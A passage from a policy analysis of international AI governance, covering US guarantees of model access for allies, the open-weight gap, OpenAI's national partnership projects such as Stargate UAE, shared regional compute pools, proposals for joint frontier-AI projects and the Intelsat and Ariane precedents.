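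**Treaties and statutes.** No company can promise uninterrupted access, because a government order overrides its contracts. The US government has made one promise of its own, that the United Arab Emirates would keep getting American chips, which officials called "ironclad". Chavez notes that this promise is not law and covers only supply to a favored buyer. Congress made the powers to cut off access permanent, and any president can cancel a predecessor's promise to use them sparingly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

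Chavez would first write limits into deals made under the American AI Exports Program and later put those limits into law. Companies in the program can already get preferential licensing, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A treaty would look more serious, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress can override it with a later statute, as it overrode India's contract for reactor fuel in 1978. Security officials would object that a law fixes the definition of a dangerous model, while the models change every few months.

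Under Chavez's proposal, the United States could cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology or stealing weights. Before doing so, it would normally give notice, allow time to fix the problem, and try lesser steps. Essential services such as health care would keep running even during a full cut-off. Rasser (2026) also wants steps short of a shutdown, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

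When the problem is a jailbreak, anyone who knows the trick can keep using it during the notice period. Chavez allows a faster track for true emergencies, which again raises the question of who decides. Another rule in the proposal would have helped more in June. When the concern is a model's ability rather than a particular customer, the government would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addresses it. Anthropic's eventual fix was narrow in this way, blocking one behaviour and sending those requests to an older model.

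**Local copies.** GPS is the best precedent for a believable American promise not to restrict access. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Other countries don't have to trust a government's restraint if it can no longer degrade the service. A copy of an AI model in the recipient's own data centre, with weights that the provider cannot lock, would give the same assurance.

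It is also the option security officials like least. Each copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights, and a host can remove the safeguards. The provider also can't make the host install a fix. Anthropic fixed Fable by changing a classifier in its own service, but if 20 governments had hosted copies, it would have had to persuade each of them to install the change. Reactor fuel can also be stolen, but unlike model weights, it can't be copied.

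**Escrow.** A neutral third party could hold the weights and release them only if the provider stopped service. Chavez reports that Microsoft has made a similar commitment for its own software, with a backup stored in Switzerland for European partners to use if the company has to cut them off. For a frontier model, escrow would limit the number of places to guard. But the release would happen just when the American government had declared the model too dangerous for foreigners to use. Escrow therefore suits commercial or political cut-offs rather than safety recalls, and it needs a referee who can quickly distinguish them. The IAEA's board does this job for the agency's fuel bank, but AI has no equivalent. The recipient would also need enough chips to run the model.

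The United States could agree to pay compensation if it broke its promise. Refunding 18 days of subscription fees would not be a deterrent, but a sum large enough to matter might make officials hesitate in a real emergency. Chavez relies on reputation instead, arguing that Washington would damage its own by breaking a promise it had publicly called ironclad. Europe has a stronger deterrent, which most countries lack, because American chip designers depend on ASML's machines. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) describes Europe as a co-producer of American technology and argues that Washington should offer its allies a stake instead of exploiting their dependence.

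Washington could make a more modest and more believable offer than the one Viola asked for. It could promise never to switch off models that have been public for, say, six months, and write that into law with notice periods for newer ones. By then officials would know most of what such a model can do, and rivals would be close to releasing something similar, so the promise would do little harm to security. Europe's hospitals and power grids could rely on the older models, though Europe wouldn't get priority access to new ones. In June the older models stayed on only because the order didn't mention them.

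### What a guarantee is worth when open models are close behind

A state that loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

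A rough estimate shows how much this reduces the value of a guarantee. Suppose a year's use of the best model is worth 100 to a state, and that this value doubles every *d* months as models improve. An open model that trails by *g* months is worth 100 × 2^(−*g*/*d*), and the state loses the rest if it has to switch to that model. The doubling times are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

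| Value doubles every | Loss if 4 months behind | Loss if 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37 | 55 |
| 12 months | 21 | 33 |
| 24 months | 11 | 18 |

With a doubling time of a year, a state with no access to closed models would lose 21 to 33 of the 100. Access can be worth no more than this in exchange for accepting limits, even if the provider shuts out every state that refuses. If states that refuse can still buy the service like any other customer, the guarantee only protects states that accept against interruptions. A state cut off for 18 days every year would lose 18/365 of 21 to 33, or between 1 and 2. Even a state that expected to be without access a fifth of the time would lose only 4 to 7 a year. Switching would add to these losses, and could be the larger part for a ministry that takes months to approve new software.

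Cyber defence is the main exception. A bank that searches for its security flaws with a model four months behind the attackers' may find them too late, so most of the value lies in having the newest model. The average gap may also understate the difference on hard tasks. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model and the strongest open model they had tested, was still far behind the leading American models at writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This helps explain why the EU spent five months asking for access to Mythos when it could download a Chinese model for free.

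Open weights have their own security problem, which no American guarantee would fix. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. AISI warns that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Governments that take this seriously will want to restrict the release of strong open weights, which would remove the recipients' fallback.

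An agreement to limit AI would change the estimate, depending on whom it bound. If every developer had to stop at the same level, open models could reach that level within months, and guaranteed access to closed models would be worth almost nothing. If the leaders carried on while everyone else stopped, the gap would grow. If value doubled every year, a state two years behind and without access would lose 75 of the 100. It would badly need the guarantee and have no model of its own to fall back on if the provider broke it.

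## Company programmes for national AI partnerships

A government that worries about losing access to a foreign model can ask for it to run inside the country. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering this and much else through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and its rivals make similar offers. Nobody has asked the partner governments to limit their own AI development in return. These deals still matter for a future bargain, because the benefits offered in exchange for limits must be better than what a state can already get without accepting any.

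### What each side brings

OpenAI (2025) promises to help a partner country build data centres within its borders so that national data can stay there. It also offers a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and public services, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. The partner invests in Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building data centres in the United States. OpenAI says this money supports "continued US-led AI leadership", and it coordinates the programme with the US government. The partner also supplies land, electricity and a large customer base in its own ministries and schools.

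These parts have different owners, and some are much easier to take away than others.

| Part | Usual owner | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | A local company or joint venture | The host government, though a foreign customer can leave |
| Chips | American cloud companies, or a local company with a US licence | Washington, by refusing licences for new ones |
| Models and ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI, or the US government by order |
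| Start-up fund | The country and OpenAI | Either, by paying in no more |
| Skills | The people trained | Nobody |

Running an American company's model locally doesn't make a country fully independent of the United States. Abu Dhabi's officials use OpenAI's models on chips in the Emirates, but OpenAI still owns the models, and an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 could shut them off too. Storing data locally doesn't fully protect it either, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control abroad.

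### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner, and its project is the largest. G42, whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser, is building the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion section of the campus, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

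Little of the announced campus exists yet. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete and expected to finish the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. On 26 October 2026, after that quarter had ended, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the opening as expected within the year. Even if the first phase opens by then, it will be 4 percent of the announced campus.

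In the Norwegian project described below, OpenAI planned to run 100,000 Nvidia chips on 230 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 87,000 chips and the whole campus about 2.2 million.

American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share four-fifths of the 500,000 chips a year in the draft agreement, and the Emirati company G42 would get the rest, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Filling the campus would take more than four years of licences at the full agreed rate.

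The first licences, worth several billion dollars, came about five months after the announcement and included nothing for G42, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The 35,000 chips that G42 was allowed to buy in November 2025 would use about 80 megawatts.

Besides the promises on security and diversion, the Emirates accepted other conditions. They must invest a dollar in America for every dollar of chips they receive, and the first licences came only after they had made concrete plans to do so. They will work with Washington to check who uses the computers. They also agreed to cut their AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

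The matching investment is large but affordable. At about $31,000 a chip, the 2025 price of an H100, half a million chips a year would cost about $16 billion, and newer chips cost more. The Emirates' broader promise to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years is harder to believe. That would be $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the Emirates' GDP, and the government hadn't divided the total into projects when the first licences were issued.

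American officials disagreed about whether they had asked for enough. At one point before Trump's visit, the plan was for about 100,000 chips a year. Some officials thought Washington got too little in return for raising this to 500,000, especially on China, and that the security terms were not detailed enough.

The war with Iran has since changed the project. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters in September that the later stages would probably be spread over several sites, with air defences and some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

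The software side has moved faster. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four more agreements that Abu Dhabi signed with OpenAI in November 2026. Under one, officials turn government rules into a form that AI systems can read, and the models check permit applications against them. A pilot already covers food imports. Each result can be traced to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The other agreements cover investment analysis, energy, and a five-year plan to sell OpenAI's models to Emirati businesses and schools.

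### What became of the other projects

OpenAI's first goal was ten country projects. By January 2026, eleven countries had signed up, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. But the data centres, the most expensive part of the offer, have mostly gone badly.

| Country | Announced plan | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts in 2026 | First stage expected by the end of the year (October 2026) |
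| Norway | 230 megawatts, about half for OpenAI | OpenAI dropped its direct purchase and Microsoft took the capacity (April 2026) |
| Britain | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | Paused (April 2026) |
| Argentina | Up to 500 megawatts and $25 billion | Not submitted to the government (May 2026) |

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for a data centre at Narvik, owned by a joint venture of the British data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker, with OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI and Nscale never concluded an agreement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft then agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at the site. OpenAI planned to lease capacity through Microsoft instead, which Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* describes as cheaper. Norway lost little, since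 it still gets a data centre and a paying customer.

Britain lost more, though its project was always small. At the Norwegian project's ratio of power to chips, even 31,000 chips would have needed only about 70 megawatts, a third of Abu Dhabi's first stage. OpenAI blamed the pause on energy costs and regulation, and said that it would go ahead when conditions were right. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), the regulatory complaint was about copyright. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), so it might have paused the project even if the British government had done everything it wanted. In October Microsoft gave up its place in another of Nscale's British data centres over doubts about the power supply. Microsoft had been the only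 publicly announced customer there, according to Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026).

Argentina's project may never have been more than an announcement. President Javier Milei's office celebrated it in October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, but OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent with a local company, Sur Energy. OpenAI would buy the computing power, and Sur Energy would have to raise the money from investment funds. *Chau GPT?* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that the economy ministry had still received no proposal seven months after the announcement.

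The programme has shifted toward things that are cheaper to deliver. In January 2026 George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs it, announced new work on schools, health, skills, disaster response and cybersecurity. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago among the first partners for schools and universities. Estonia is putting an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. In November 2026 Chile signed a memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups, with support from the American AI Exports Program. The memorandum is not binding and does not specify any investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

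### What the rivals offer

Microsoft was the first to invest in the Emirates, putting $1.5 billion into the Emirati company G42 in April 2024. It did so largely because G42 promised to end its ties with the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Microsoft has since expanded its own data centres in the country, and said in November 2025 that its spending there would reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. It has a better record of delivery than OpenAI, mainly because its existing cloud business could pay for the data centres.

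Nvidia sells governments and their national companies the hardware and lets them decide what to run on it. In October 2025 it announced more than 260,000 chips for South Korea, divided between the government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. These buyers own their chips and can train their own models on them, so Nvidia's main leverage over them is its control of future sales.

Google and Anthropic mostly offer access and expertise. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, agreed in December 2025 to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and to open an automated laboratory in Britain. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Britain in February 2025 about using its models in public services, and later began a trial with teachers in Iceland. Neither agreement with Britain included the kind of national data centre that OpenAI advertised.

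The French developer Mistral makes the strongest promise of independence. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and customers can install even its commercial models on their own machines. The French armed forces have an agreement to use its models on infrastructure that France controls. The US government cannot order Mistral to switch off those copies. But Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones, and it buys its chips from Nvidia, an American company.

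### Do any of these deals require restraint?

The announced terms do not require a government to stop or slow its own AI development. OpenAI describes its purpose as helping governments build "sovereign AI capability", which is closer to encouraging that development. Abu Dhabi's government research institute has published its own Falcon models since 2023, and no public condition of the Stargate deal prevents it from continuing to do so.

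The American terms on large training runs have become looser. The framework of January 2025 would have required approved Emirati companies to get American permission for very large runs. G42's 35,000 chips, running at a third of their top speed, could pass the framework's threshold in four to six weeks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions conditions on security and reporting but no ban on large training runs, though the licences may contain one.

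The closest thing to restraint is the Emirates' promise to cut AI ties with China, which limits whom they buy from but not what they build. They gave up little by making it at the time. Huawei was offering potential customers in the Emirates a few thousand chips of an older type and remote use of better systems in China, while the Americans were offering up to half a million chips a year. The promise may become a greater disadvantage later, because without a second supplier the Emirates will find it harder to refuse further American requests.

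### What the partnerships could add to a bargain

The companies could deliver the AI access offered in a treaty, because they now have contracts and local staff in partner countries, and officials there know how to use the models. Extending the Chilean memorandum would be much faster than setting up a new international agency.

The data centres could also help with verification. American companies would run most of the computers on the Abu Dhabi campus, and they have to know who their customers are. If the Emirates agreed not to train models above some size, the US government could check compliance fairly easily. The Emirates could not check American laboratories in the same way. They are paying for data centres in America and, as an investor, could ask for some right to inspect what runs there, but no announced term gives them one.

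Companies already provide the benefits without asking for restraint, which makes it harder to trade the benefits for limits. In the invented example used earlier, accepting a limit leaves a state 100 worse off than refusing, and the state needs a payment of 180 if half of every payment goes to offset the offence it causes. Suppose a partnership is worth 30 to that state. Offering it again as part of a treaty adds nothing, because the state keeps it if it refuses. The provider could instead threaten to end the partnership. The state would then lose 30 by refusing, so accepting the limit would leave it only 70 worse off than refusing, and the required payment would fall from 180 to 120. But if the threat caused another 30 of offence, the required payment would go back up to 180.

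Providers would do better to reserve some benefits for a treaty, such as early access to new models or a guarantee against cut-offs, than to threaten to withdraw access they have already sold. A company can't do this alone, because its competitors would sell the same benefits unconditionally and it can't promise that its government will let the sales continue.

### Why governments sign

Emirati leaders have an economic reason to take part, since they want the country to earn a smaller share of its income from oil. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business. OpenAI says the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. But with four-fifths of the chips under American control, much of the country's income from the project would come from building the site, supplying its power and investing in the companies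 that use it.

Security is a second motive, because a site full of American computers gives Washington another reason to defend the country. But the site also gave Iran another target, next to an air base that houses American troops.

Governments describe the deals in ways that show they want to be seen as AI nations. Abu Dhabi says it wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government. OpenAI said the Emirates would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, although people there could already use it. Milei's office said its data centre would put Argentina at the forefront of the global AI industry.

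This language is weak evidence, since governments usually talk this way when they open something. The terms of the agreements are somewhat better evidence. A government that mainly wanted income would insist on binding investment, but Argentina and Chile announced agreements that guaranteed none, which suggests they valued the announcement itself. Argentina's government may have wanted votes more than international rank, and signing a letter or a memorandum commits a government to almost nothing, so neither case shows how much a government would give up to be seen as an AI nation.

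The Emirates did pay, but their motives are too mixed to separate. Their officials' frustration at the slow pace of licences suggests that they wanted the chips and not only the ceremony. But a government that only wanted to use AI, for tasks such as checking food-import permits, could rent computing abroad and wouldn't need a 5-gigawatt campus. Exports, military ties and prestige could each explain why the Emirates wanted one.

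### Dependence and bargaining power

Critics of such deals can point to the table of owners above. The chips and models come from American companies under American law. The longer a ministry uses one company's system, the more its staff, software and procedures fit that system, and the harder it is to leave. School programmes extend this dependence to people who have not yet started work. The host may also have to supply a lot of electricity. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

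A company can also leave for non-political reasons. The US government did not order OpenAI's retreat from Britain and Norway, and a US guarantee of access would not have prevented it.

Supporters reply that countries that refuse this kind of dependence would have less AI. At a conference in Malaysia in May 2025, G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, said of such arrangements that "this is probably as sovereign as it will get". According to Fortune (2025), he suggested that countries use open models for particular purposes, such as government services, when other routes cost too much. Osborne, who runs the programme that sells AI to these countries, argues that those slow to adopt it risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse. His concern is reasonable despite his commercial interest.

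Some of what a partner gains outlasts the partnership. Narvik's power supply was as useful to Microsoft as to OpenAI. Civil servants who learn to check a model's work can do so with any model. Abu Dhabi's machine-readable rules should also work with a competitor's system if the government keeps the files and the format isn't tied to OpenAI's software.

The claim about bargaining power depends much more on who the partner is. The Emirates can offer cheap energy and the large sums OpenAI needs. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company would be slow to abandon a large investor, and American cloud companies with buildings in Abu Dhabi would lobby against an order to close them. Even so, the Emirates waited months for their first licences,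 and G42 waited longer.

Chile has no comparable leverage over OpenAI. But a memorandum on training creates little dependence, and Chile could hire another company next year. The countries most at risk are those that build a foreign model deeply into their public services without owning data centres or a share in the company. OpenAI (2025) promised Australia local infrastructure, skills training and help for start-ups. Australia could end up in that group if the training arrives but the infrastructure doesn't, as happened with the first British plans, though it is rich enough to buy computing power elsewhere. Poorer countries could protect themselves more cheaply by requiring that any system they adopt also run on an open-weight model, and by testing the switch before they need it.

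## Shared computing centres and jointly run AI projects

States that don't want to depend on a foreign AI company could jointly own computing centres or AI projects instead. Some proposals would give computing time to countries that have little of it. Others would give states a vote in a project that builds frontier models, usually in exchange for a promise that nobody will build them anywhere else. The two offers differ greatly in cost, and only the second gives states a say in how frontier AI is developed.

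### The Bridgetown call for regional pools

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. The summit's formal statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is less specific, asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

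The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked at the summit for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with common testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, according to a UN report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither report mentions a link between the fund and the framework, so a country could apparently take the computing time without accepting any limit.

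Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, had a different complaint, that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She also wanted buyers to have a "kill switch" for foreign models, so that Barbados could shut off one that had become dangerous. Europeans, by contrast, had worried since June that Washington could switch off a model they relied on. A pool of chips would help with either kind of shutdown only if the country ran its own copy of a model on them.

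The day before the summit, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the options as using existing systems, adapting open-weight models or building small models for particular tasks. The panel thinks a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and well-chosen local data. It considers data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

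Computing power is only one of the shortages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that about 24 percent of the world's people were still offline in 2026. Chips would not help these people without an internet connection. In the second quarter, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 16.2 percent in the Global South.

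If the panel is right, most countries would lose little by promising not to build frontier models, and might make that promise in exchange for modest benefits. This is probably true for uses such as crop advice or clinic records, where a year-old model may be good enough, but the argument is weaker for cyber defence. The conclusion would also suit the states that already have frontier models.

### How far a pool is from a frontier model

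Suppose that fifteen countries share 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The pool is invented, but a region could plausibly afford one. If each chip runs at a third of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, then in a year the pool does

4,000 × (989 × 10¹² ÷ 3) × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A frontier training run might take 10²⁷ operations, the level above which developers would need permission under a plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, an Oxford research organisation. The shared computing pool would need 24 years to complete one such run, even if it did nothing else.

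| | Regional pool | One frontier run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 4,000 | about 350,000 |
| Price of the chips | $124 million | $10.9 billion |
| Power, with cooling | 5.6 megawatts | 490 megawatts |
| Operations in 100 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The pool looks much better suited to the work the panel has in mind. Training takes roughly 6 × (parameters) × (tokens) operations, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. Adapting an open model with 70 billion parameters to a local language, using 10 billion tokens of text, takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Forty of the 4,000 chips could do that in under four days, and the whole pool could do it almost 10,000 times a year.

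Such a pool is also affordable. If servers, networks and buildings cost as much as the chips, and the equipment lasted five years, the pool would cost about $50 million a year. Electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $10 million a year. The total is a little over half of what the Montreal Protocol's fund has paid out in an average year.

A pool is a weak tool for negotiating limits on AI, though. These fifteen countries have no frontier model to give up, so the leading states would mainly be paying for goodwill.

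Whether a pool is harmless also depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and this pool could complete a run of that size in nine days. If training methods keep improving at the rate they cite, in three years the pool would need only about eleven months to train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today. Inspectors would therefore want to monitor the pool, which would be easier at one site than with chips spread across fifteen countries.

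The countries would own the chips but would still need the US government's permission for some replacements, and renting to some customers could cause them problems. Under the American rule of November 2026, a pool of this size that rented a fifth of its chips to companies based in China would exceed the threshold above which sellers need a licence.

### Three designs for a joint frontier project

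The least restrictive design is the Frontier AI Collaborative, under which other developers could continue their work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an international partnership between governments and companies that would develop or acquire strong models and help poorer societies use them. The paper's precedents include Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's fuel bank. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that a share in the technology could persuade states to join a system of AI rules. A separate body would be responsible for the rules.

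Ho and colleagues see two problems with the Collaborative. It might not be able to distribute its best systems widely, because the same general-purpose model can help both a hospital and someone who wants to make a weapon. And many of the intended users lack the infrastructure and training to benefit, a point the UN panel also makes.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do almost any economically valuable work that people can do. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs outside the consortium. They would also deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

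The consortium's researchers would first look for safer designs that match the abilities of existing models, and would build more capable models only after proving those designs safe. Members would share the results. Scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, would probably come first, and sharing them with one more country would cost almost nothing. Income from more general systems might follow.

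This ban would be much less unequal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, since American and Chinese companies would have to stop too. That also gives reason to doubt that it will happen, because the two leading states would have to move their most valuable industry into a common laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether the ban is politically feasible.

Forethought's 2026 plan, which is labelled as work in progress, is designed to be more acceptable to Washington. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside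 the project.

Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped frontier training would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade, much as nonmembers would lose chips under Chips for Peace.

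The restraint is very unequal, since the project speeds up while everyone else stops. The argument for this arrangement is that a developer with a large lead can slow down at dangerous moments because nobody is close behind. That may be true, but the plan doesn't require the people in charge to use their lead this way. It would also speed up what Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

### Intelsat, the satellite precedent

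Forethought borrows its design from Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Intelsat is a useful test because the leading state offered others a share in a strategic technology, and they accepted a limit on building their own systems.

Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* recounts that in 1961 President Kennedy offered American leadership in bringing satellite communications to the whole world. The Soviet Union had just put the first man into space, and Kennedy wanted a victory that developing countries would notice. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served mainly rich countries.

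Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to lead the work. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members paid for a share of the satellites and got telephone links, a return on their money and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. They could also own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts only if price and quality were competitive, which favored the Americans.

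In return, members accepted a single global system and could not set up regional rivals. The Europeans gave up little at first by accepting this limit. They had considered threatening to build their own system, then realised that they lacked the technology.

The United States dominated the voting. Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii. This gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent as new members joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if 60 days passed without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly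 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, but the Europeans still disliked the arrangement. In 1964 they had obtained a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later, which turned out to matter more than the voting rules. The Americans knew they had to make this commitment to get a quick deal on their own terms.

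The talks opened in Washington in 1969 and took more than two years. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost management of the satellites in a transition that lasted until 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote. The United States had wanted to keep the ban on separate systems, but the final text let a member set one up if it first consulted Intelsat, partly to check that the new satellites would not cause the common system serious economic harm.

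| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, from 1973 | Forethought's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60 percent, at least 50.5 | At most 40 percent | 52 percent |
| A body with one vote per country | No | Yes | Only among the nine founders |
| Rivals | Barred | Allowed after consultation | Barred above 10²⁷ operations |
| Who runs the technology | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, by 1979 | Hired companies |
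| Promise to renegotiate | Yes | No fixed date | Yes, by 2045 at the latest |

The project achieved its own aims. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. Intelsat later lost some business to regional systems in Europe, the Arab world and Indonesia, and then more to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

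The members pressed for votes and management, although they already had the satellite links. This resembles Japan's demand for parity, but money was also a motive, because whoever managed the system strongly influenced who got the contracts. Governments that wanted work for their own aerospace companies would have asked for the same changes as governments that resented American control.

The promise to renegotiate helped the Europeans because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Under a ban on frontier training, the lead would probably grow instead, so the other members would renegotiate with a weaker threat to leave. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it becomes more dominant. The 2026 plan would set permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is earlier, so the hardest bargaining could happen just after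 the project had built the AGI that everyone wanted a say in. A date before AGI would suit the weaker members much better.

### Did American launch conditions create Ariane?

Intelsat's limit on rivals depended on American rockets, since a country that could build a satellite still had to get it into orbit. The presidential directive *NSAM 338* (1965) committed the United States to a single global system and reserved the right to refuse space technology to other countries. Before the 1969 talks, American officials did not want to promise to launch any satellite that might compete with Intelsat. They hesitated even over a Canadian domestic satellite, because France would ask the same for Symphonie, a communications satellite it was building with West Germany.

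The two Symphonie satellites eventually launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. This condition ended the designers' plan for the satellites to compete with Intelsat.

According to ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the American terms gave Europe the impetus to develop its own rocket. ArianeGroup makes the Ariane rockets, so a story about winning independence from American restrictions suits it. The dates are consistent with this account, since ten European countries had known the American attitude for years when they approved Ariane in Brussels on 31 July 1973. According to CNES, the French space agency, the stated aim was an independent launch capability.

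But Europe had wanted its own rocket long before anyone refused to launch Symphonie. France launched a satellite on its Diamant rocket in 1965, and several European governments had been working on a larger rocket, Europa, since the early 1960s. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and they abandoned it in the spring of 1973, a few months before they approved Ariane. Dubois, in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*, likewise treats the Symphonie launch deal as a consequence of Europa's failure.

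The claim is about half right. Europe needed a new rocket in 1973 because Europa had failed, but France refused to buy American launches instead largely because of Symphonie. Without Symphonie, the other governments might well have listened to those who thought a European rocket was a waste of money. Ariane first flew on Christmas Eve 1979 and became one of the main commercial launchers of the 1980s. The Americans had protected Intelsat for a few years and helped to create a competitor for their own rockets.

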